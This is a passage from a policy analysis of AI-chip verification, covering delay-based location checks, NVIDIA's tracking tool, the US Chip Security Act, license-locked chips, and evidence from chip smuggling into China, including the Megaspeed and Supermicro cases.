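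Inspectors must also arrive soon after they name the chip they want to see. With a week's notice, an owner could bring a chip back for the visit, and the formula would then overstate the chance of detection. Video calls would make quick checks easier, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that they are easier to fake than a physical visit and that AI could generate the video.

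### Why sampling cannot find unregistered chips

Sampling from the registry cannot detect unregistered chips. If all 10 million registered chips are in place and another 29,000 are unregistered, f and the chance of detection are both zero, even if inspectors visit every registered chip.

Accountants checking a company's stock trace some entries from the ledger to the warehouse to confirm that the goods exist, and some goods from the warehouse to the ledger to confirm that the ledger is complete. Chip inspectors can likewise pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry. If 1 percent of the chips in the inspected buildings were unregistered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with about 95 percent probability.

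This second check is worth doing at every visit because it takes little extra time and can expose an undeclared cluster inside a known data center. But it covers only the buildings that inspectors enter. Neither this check nor the first can select chips at an undeclared site.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

An inspection shows where a chip was on one day, but an automatic check can run every hour. In a delay-based check, the verifier uses a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server. The server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and records how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

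Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 1,000 kilometers away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because indirect cables, busy routers and the chip's signing time all add delay. An owner can make a chip appear farther away by slowing its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. If part of the route might use radio, which travels at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, the safe limit rises to 1,500 kilometers.

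Suppose the registry lists a chip in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it, but not Indonesia or another building in Malaysia. A landmark in Hanoi, roughly 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

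IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often fail to penetrate data center walls.

The equipment is fairly cheap. According to *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. It also estimates that a global system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so the verifier might be able to rent existing machines instead.

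The timing shows where the signing key is, which is also where the chip is only if the key has never left it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, which would let another machine reply in the chip's place. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognized individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. Until such methods mature, inspectors should also visit some of the chips that reply correctly and examine them for tampering.

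### When a chip doesn't reply

A missing reply doesn't show where the chip is. The chip may be broken, disconnected for security reasons or in a warehouse, or someone may have taken it to another country. IAPS notes that delay-based checks reveal little about chips in transit or storage before installation.

Silence is still useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose 1 percent of registered chips have left their declared sites and never reply, while 4 percent of the others are silent for ordinary reasons. About 5 percent of all chips would then be silent, and one in five of those would be missing. Inspectors who looked for 14 randomly selected silent chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They would need to look for about 300 chips selected from the full registry to have the same chance. If missing chips can fake a reply, silence won't reveal them,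 so inspectors also need to sample chips that reply.

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the costs of delay-based checks and physical inspections. The summary on CSET's *export controls* page says that delay-based checks, which it calls ping-based, are more cost-effective, and recommends combining them with a small number of inspections.

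A rough calculation supports checking every chip by signal and a few in person. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, puts the average compensation of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, each physical check would cost $240 in compensation alone. Checking a million chips once would cost $240 million, far more than running the landmark servers for a year, while checking a random sample of 300 would cost $72,000.

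Neither check shows who is using the chip, so a customer abroad could rent a chip and use it for an undeclared training run while it passes every location check.

### How much of the installed base NVIDIA's tool covers

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for its customers, in December 2025. Data-center operators install an open-source program that sends readings from their servers to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips, NVIDIA therefore has to place more trust in the operator's software. Before the release, TRT World reported that the tool would estimate chips' locations from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers.

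The tool was voluntary at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that in November 2026, NVIDIA began requiring it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want official partner status. The same article notes that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the tool.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use the tool for US government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It also said that it would check customers' sites after delivery and that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start,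 which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused.

The table compares 100,000 GPUs with several measures of the installed base. Where the base is measured in H100e, the lower share applies if every covered GPU is an H100, and the higher share applies if each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Compared with | Size | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs outside China and Blackwell GPUs sold by late 2025, from NVIDIA's disclosures | 7 million GPUs | 1.4% |
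| AI compute sold by the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's estimates | 20 million H100e | 0.5–1.3% |
| AI compute sold by the end of 2026, if growth continues | 45 million H100e | 0.2–0.6% |

The last row is the closest to the position in December 2026. This is consistent with an NVIDIA spokesperson's reference to "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If that means at least 20 million, the tool covers no more than about 0.5 percent of them, although the total may include GPUs of little use for large training runs.

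Even these small shares probably overstate how much the tool helps with detection. Most of the covered operators presumably joined voluntarily, and a company hiding chips has little reason to join. The new requirement could improve coverage if NVIDIA enforces it by withholding further sales. It would still leave out chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei design, and NVIDIA chips that have passed to owners NVIDIA doesn't know.

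### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory for exported chips. The original text of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

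The revised bill is less specific. A June 2026 version from the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the department a year and calls for a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. An earlier draft from the House Rules Committee lists several mechanisms that would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
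- periodic certification by a US company, or its subsidiary, that it still securely controls the chips
- ping-based location verification

The choice of mechanism matters because a delay-based check measures something the owner cannot easily alter, while a certification is only as reliable as the company that signs it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners might have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording the essay quotes does allow for this. The Commerce Department could fix the problem by requiring audits at short notice.

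The June text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad would seem to fall outside the requirement until someone moved it or changed its owner. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the department would have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement, and companies could export millions more chips in the meantime.

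As first introduced, the bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. CBO expects BIS to need ten more employees for the work and to spend $12 million on it over 2026–2031. Those employees would write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so exporters or their customers would presumably do most of the inspections.

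Eastland reported that the bill changed little in the negotiations that attached it to the annual defense bill. In early December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. In November, the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

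### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It argued that the requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In a July 2025 letter, the association and other trade groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress passed any law. Transformer reports that they also feared the law would cost too much and miss its goals.

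Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, disagrees. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he says that the technology is readily available and that NVIDIA has already built much of it into its chips. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said privately that they could comply, but had never put this in writing. The company has not confirmed his account.

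The demonstration with H100s gives engineers more direct evidence. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes ping-based checks as one of several relatively mature methods.

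NVIDIA's decision to require tracking of some customers made it harder to argue that tracking is unworkable, but there is still some reason to call it unproven. The available demonstrations show that cooperative owners can report their chips' locations, but not that the system would catch a government or company trying to deceive it. Large trials in which independent experts attack the system would provide better evidence than more installations at cooperative sites.

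Other critics worry about side effects. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips. This is a reason to keep the feature small and let outside experts examine its code. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* says honest companies would bear most of the cost and spend time on false alarms. With 10 million chips, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 10,000 cases to resolve in every round of checks. Repeating failed checks would settle many of them, but an owner with a poor network connection could still face regular investigations.

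### Chips that need a license to run

If the Act passes, it may help the government learn that a chip has left its approved site, but the chip will continue to work. Under licensed operation, each chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid license, a signed message that names the chip and grants it a fixed amount of running time or number of operations. The chip would check the signature against a key from the factory, count down the allowance, and slow down or stop when it ran out. The owner could load a new license from a storage device, so the chip would not need to be online.

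The licensing authority would renew licenses only for chips whose location and use the verifier had confirmed. A hidden chip would get no renewal and would eventually stop working, even if nobody found it. This is the only approach to checking a registry that limits what chips can do after the verifier has lost track of them.

The limit depends on the length of the license:

hidden compute ≤ hidden chips × peak rate × utilization × time left on their licenses

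At 40 percent utilization, 29,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with 30 days left on their licenses, or about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> with seven days left. If the chips needed no licenses, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. A prover would need about 97,000 hidden H100s to reach that total in 30 days. A license that counts operations instead of days would also remove the uncertainty about utilization.

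This protection depends on the lock being hard to break. Inspectors can examine registered chips for tampering, but they never see the hidden ones, so the owner has unlimited time to attack them. If unlocking a chip required delicate physical work, doing it 29,000 times would be slow and expensive. But a software flaw that worked on every chip would let the owner unlock them all without that work. Hidden chips that left the factory without a lock would also keep running, because the verifier cannot force their owner to install new firmware.

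Licensing also creates a security risk for honest owners. Anyone who controlled the licensing key could shut down a large share of a country's AI computing by refusing to renew its licenses. A technical failure or a successful attack on the licensing authority might do the same. Longer licenses would give owners more time to recover, but would also let hidden chips run for longer. Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would reduce the damage, but hidden chips would keep some useful capacity.

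The political obstacles may be greater. NVIDIA has publicly opposed kill switches, and China's cybersecurity regulator questioned the company about whether even location features could act as backdoors, according to TRT World. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether other countries could accept the risks of chips that the US can shut down remotely. The Chip Security Act avoids the issue with a clause, quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, under which nothing in the Act may be read as requiring a kill switch or another mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. CAIS Action Fund is an advocacy group that supports the bill. But Foster plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before going online, Infobae reports.

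Better access to chips might persuade some buyers to accept restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes making it easier to export chips to allied and neutral countries if the chips have features that reduce misuse. But a customer with guaranteed access today may still worry that a new US administration will revoke it.

Several governments could share control of the licensing key. If any one of three parties could issue a license, no single party could shut down the chips, but the least strict could keep a violator's chips running. If all three had to sign, each could cut off everyone else. Requiring two of three signatures would reduce both risks, though two allies could still act together against the third. A government that fears this has a reason to make its own chips without a lock, and it may not register them either.

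## What smuggled chips reveal about tracking

Nobody has yet tested location checks or chip licenses on a large scale against owners who wanted to deceive the verifier. The closest substitute is the record of smuggling to China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but traders have still moved large numbers of them there. Estimates of how many they moved also indicate how many chips a tracking system can lose track of. A registry might lose track of fewer, because the smugglers faced a weak system made up mostly of export permits, customers' written promises and occasional inspections.

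### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that traders had smuggled about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's. It would be enough for about 23 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

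The study first lists alleged cases from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s, the generation before the H100.

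A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain (diversion) and then reach a user in China (resale). Epoch AI estimated the total separately from each end. On the diversion side, the calculation is roughly

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China / share detected

Epoch AI first discounts the alleged 282,000 H100e, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did, and that reports are about 80 percent accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100e. If these cases represent a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

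The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that these sellers handle about 82 percent of the total, and including chips that buyers import without them raises the figure to about 146,000. For 2024 and 2025 combined, with a wider range of assumptions for 2025, the median resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

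Epoch AI's headline figure is an average of the two simulations, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is reasonable only to the extent that the two estimates have independent errors. But some of the same traders appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the Supermicro servers that reporters saw for sale in China may be the ones in the indictment. The published interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty somewhat.

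### Why the detection rate drives the result

The smuggling cases provide some evidence for every term in the diversion formula except the detection rate. Nobody can observe that rate directly, because doing so would require knowing how much smuggling went unnoticed. Epoch AI based its median estimate of about 25 percent partly on research into other offenses, which found detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments.

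The range around the median is very wide. The main text of the study gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. Applied to the same 150,000 H100e, these rates lead to very different totals:

| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled compute (H100e) | Equivalent 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 52 |
| 25% | 600,000 | 21 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 9 |
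| 80% | 190,000 | 7 |

Varying this number alone reproduces nearly the full width of the published diversion interval. The discrepancy between the text and the footnote affects only the low end, which would be about 60,000 H100e higher if the limit were 60 percent. That difference is small compared with the overall uncertainty, but enough for two large training runs.

New cases may help narrow the range. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a California man in October 2026 with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. This case is not in Epoch AI's table. If many more shipments from 2024 and 2025 come to light, that will show that only a small share was public in April 2026. If investigators keep looking and find few, a higher detection rate will become more plausible.

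### How the estimates compare

The first major estimate, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

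| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Total H100e, 2024–2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 216,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The totals differ more in H100e than in chip counts because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. It expects about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 to be Blackwells, partly because reporters found them widely available in China. A verifier who knew only how many chips were missing could therefore misjudge the missing computing power.

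These estimates share inputs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. An error in those ranges would affect all three estimates.

None of these researchers could have found the smuggled chips by subtracting known holdings from world production. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed a double count of about 1 million H100e from its world total. That error was larger than the median smuggling estimate Epoch published two weeks later. Accounts of a single company or trade route can reveal smaller gaps, and three examples show how much such accounts can establish.

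### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 GPUs

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The account is therefore short by

136,000 imported − 86,000 located = 50,000 GPUs

The missing chips make up 37 percent of Megaspeed's imports. They equal about 111,000 H100e, enough for almost four 100-day runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only about 0.6 percent of the world's AI compute. The discrepancy is obvious in one company's accounts, though it would be too small to notice in an estimate of the world total.

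The calculation cannot show where the missing GPUs went. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a data center, and others may have arrived after NVIDIA's count. A list of serial numbers would let an inspector check these explanations one chip at a time.

The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) reports that police later raided the company's Indonesian unit at the FBI's request and found server racks that had no GPUs and appeared never to have been unpacked. An unnamed Indonesian official alleged that most of Megaspeed's NVIDIA hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and said investigators believed much of it had then gone to China. These claims come from one anonymous source, who didn't identify the chips.

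The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. In May 2025 the department asked NVIDIA for sales records, and in June NVIDIA stopped selling to the company. Shipping records in NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) show that Megaspeed's Indonesian unit imported NVIDIA hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a subsidiary of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Deliveries apparently continued after NVIDIA's ban, which suggests that one seller's ban does little to stop a buyer when other companies assemble and sell the servers.

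The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. Later that month, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies because of the risk of diversion. Blacklisting restricts what a company can buy but is not a conviction. HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The large shortfall is well documented, but no court has found that the chips went to China.

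### A serial number found in Shanghai

A related case shows how serial numbers can help trace chips. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg had found the serial numbers in Chinese financing documents. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte said three days later that it had traced the serial numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

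A Gigabyte spokesperson said the company had obtained every export permit it needed and the customer's written promise not to resell the rack to a restricted destination (*Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, The Rakyat Post, 2026). Gigabyte did not learn from either that the rack had moved. Even after tracing the serial numbers, it said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It did not name the customer, and Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack, as *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes.

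Identifying the first buyer took only days once the serial number was known, but finding that number took about a year and depended on someone including it in a financing document. A registry would make such tracing routine and could list every recorded holder after the first. But the verifier would still need a way to notice that a particular chip was missing from its declared site.

### Supermicro's dummy servers

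Prosecutors allege that the people hiding the chips in the Supermicro case prepared for inspectors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and company executives allegedly used false documents to present the company as the final user, while brokers arranged sales to customers in China. News reports identify the manufacturer as Supermicro, which is not a defendant.

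The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers the company bought. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege in the indictment that "most" of the servers went there, so Epoch AI treats the diverted share as anywhere from half to all of the purchases.

Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, after moving serial-number labels onto them. An inspector who compared the labels with a purchase list would have found that the serial numbers matched, even though the servers were dummies.

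More inspections would not have solved this problem. The sampling formula for registered chips assumes that the inspector can tell when a chip is missing. If a dummy passes as genuine, the chance of detection is zero however many labels the inspector checks. Inspectors could detect dummies by switching on a random sample of chips and having each one sign a fresh number with its built-in key.

A seller could make a simpler check before shipping servers by asking where the customer has enough power to run them. Here, that might have raised doubts even earlier. The indictment says the buyer did not have the capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that the purchases contained about 80,000 GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave needed 1,472 watts per GPU in 2024. At that rate, the purchased GPUs would have required about 118 megawatts, and the newer models among them would have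 needed more per GPU.

The legal case has advanced further than the one against Megaspeed. In October 2026, Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, Constantin reports. His sentencing is in September 2027. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against the other two or the full $2.5 billion.

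### A $3.2 billion gap in trade records

Investigators can use trade statistics to check a whole route without access to any company's records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. In principle, the two figures should cover the same goods. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case.

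This calculation gives only a rough sense of scale. Countries can value and classify the same shipment differently, and goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in a country's export figures. Some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. The gap probably overlaps with the company cases, so adding it to the 282,000 H100e of alleged smuggling could count some chips twice. Epoch AI describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling, and the statistics don't identify any company or person that a court could try.

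Malaysian seizures provide more direct evidence that smugglers use this route, though on a much smaller scale. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's main airport on 15 October 2026. The servers had been falsely declared as electric components. Officers had seized another 72 servers in June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the value of all seizures linked to the suspected network at more than $25 million. That is less than 1 percent of the trade gap, though the two figures cover different years. Customs officials did not identify the final destination, so it is not certain that these servers were going to China.

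Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping US-designed AI chips since 2025, but The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports. The difficulty may be tracking chips after import, since the trade minister has asked NVIDIA to identify its Malaysian customers. Permits are of limited use when the government doesn't know who holds the chips.

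C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found official purchasing records showing that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were worth $1.7 million and formed part of larger contracts. This helps confirm that restricted chips reach users in China, but it shows little about the total number.

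### NVIDIA's position

As NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Quartz, he argued that the largest servers are easy to track because they weigh nearly two tons. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him.

Current evidence does not support Huang's claim. Epoch AI's table includes 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, reached China, and Sun's guilty plea came later. The rack in Shanghai was also one of the large systems that Huang had said would be hard to smuggle. Weight does not limit the total much. If each rack weighs two tons and holds about 180 H100e, the hardware for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would weigh about 320 tons, which is not much for a commercial port.

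In *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Jacobs reports another NVIDIA argument, that smuggled servers are often short-lived because they get no official support or software updates. Losing support probably makes a large cluster harder to run and more likely to fail. But chips can keep computing without support, and a training run may last only 100 days.

A more defensible claim would be that diversion is small compared with NVIDIA's business. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations together involve about $4.2 billion of hardware over two years, while NVIDIA's computing revenue was about $102 billion in the year to January 2025 alone. This may well be insignificant to an investor, but it could be a serious failure of tracking for a verifier, because the alleged cases alone involve enough computing power for almost ten large training runs.

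### How far the lesson applies to an agreement

Export controls probably lead to more smuggling than an agreed verification regime would. They block legal purchases, so Chinese companies that want the best chips for ordinary commercial reasons become customers for smugglers. Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The incentive to smuggle grew when the US restricted the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that traders smuggled more than $1 billion of AI chips into China from April to July 2025.

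An agreement that let China buy chips openly, provided it declared them, would remove most of the demand for smuggled chips. The remaining buyers would mainly be those who wanted to hide how they used them. If the agreement instead capped how many chips a country could own, a black market might return.

Export controls also operate without the importing state's help. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese authorities have little reason to stop the trade. If China joined an agreement, it would have to investigate missing chips and let inspectors into its data centers. A registry would give the inspectors serial numbers to look for.

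These changes would have to cut the share of AI compute lost to about a fiftieth of what it was under existing controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3.3 percent of the world's AI compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The world may have 45 million H100e by the end of 2026, and a tracking system would have to keep losses below 29,000 of them, or 0.064 percent.

So far the comparison assumes that the importing state is honest. A state that wants to cheat could hide chips far better than traders can. Epoch AI notes that journalists can observe gray-market sellers partly because they are looking for clients, while schemes inside a single organization are harder to uncover. Much of the other evidence would also disappear or become unreliable.

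| Evidence | What it revealed about smuggling | Use against a state hiding its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' advertisements | Number of traders and typical orders | None if the state has no outside customers |
| Chinese import statistics | $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia | Depends on the state publishing accurate figures |
| Financing documents | Serial numbers of the Shanghai rack | Unlikely to exist if the state pays directly |
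| Foreign sellers' records | First buyer of that rack | Still useful for imported chips, but not for domestic ones |
| Accomplices | Sun's guilty plea | Possible if participants defect or travel abroad |
| Counts at declared sites | Megaspeed's missing 50,000 GPUs | Useful if inspectors have access and can recognize dummies |

The most useful evidence against a state is likely to come from factories, foreign sellers and inspections, and an agreement would have to secure access to these in advance. Evidence from the black market would be much weaker. If a state built a secret cluster without offering smuggled chips for sale, a verifier who searched Chinese online marketplaces would find no sign of it.

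The 25 percent detection rate doesn't transfer directly either, because it measures the share of smuggled compute that became public, not the chance of catching a particular buyer. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up most of the detected compute, and their alleged diversions involved many shipments, each of which could have attracted attention. A state that needed only 29,000 H100e would create fewer chances of detection. Ten percent, the low end of Epoch AI's range, would be a more cautious starting point, and the true figure for a state could be even lower.

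If investigators rarely detect smuggling, an absence of reports is only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has secretly imported enough chips for a training run, and that investigators would have had a 10 percent chance of finding evidence of any such imports. If they find none, the verifier's estimate should fall only to about 9.1 percent. With a 25 percent chance of detection, it should fall to about 7.7 percent.

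Late detection is another weakness. The Shanghai rack became public about a year after Gigabyte shipped it. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, about ten months after the $510 million of alleged shipments, which is enough time for three 100-day training runs. The prospect of eventual discovery might deter a company whose executives fear prison, but it would deter a government less if that government expected to have its model by then.

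## Older GPUs that cannot attest

NVIDIA's GPUs from before late 2022 can't sign a statement even when the owner cooperates, whereas many of the smuggled chips could if a verifier managed to contact them. Well over a million of these older GPUs may still work. They supply a small and shrinking share of the world's AI compute, but the models they could train may be getting better.

### Which chips can attest

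NVIDIA says its GPUs have authenticated their boot firmware since the Volta generation (the V100, from 2017). Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. These features help the chip reject tampered firmware but give a remote verifier nothing to check. The next generation, Hopper, added measured boot and an on-chip root of trust, which are the basis of a signed report. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supported but nothing older.

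The table adds up sales estimates from Epoch AI, which start in 2022 for NVIDIA and Google and in 2024 for the others. The Amazon row uses the number of Trainium2 chips that Amazon later disclosed.

| Chips | Can an outsider check a signed report? | Sold by late 2025 (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere | No | 0.32 million | 2% |
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes, in supported configurations | 4.65 million | 27% |
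| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes, for most models | 6.41 million | 37% |
| Google TPUs | Needs separate proof | 3.10 million | 18% |
| Amazon | Needs separate proof | 1.14 million | 7% |
| AMD | Needs separate proof | 1.02 million | 6% |
| Huawei | Needs separate proof | 0.71 million | 4% |

NVIDIA's documents don't establish whether the chips in the last four rows, which make up about a third of the total, can attest. Huawei has built or announced some form of confidential computing, but a verifier also needs a list of supported models, a certificate chain it can trace and the measurements to expect. Until a designer provides these, it is prudent to count its chips as unattested. Google and Amazon pose a further problem because they design chips mainly for their own data centers. If Google were the prover, it would be vouching for its own TPUs.

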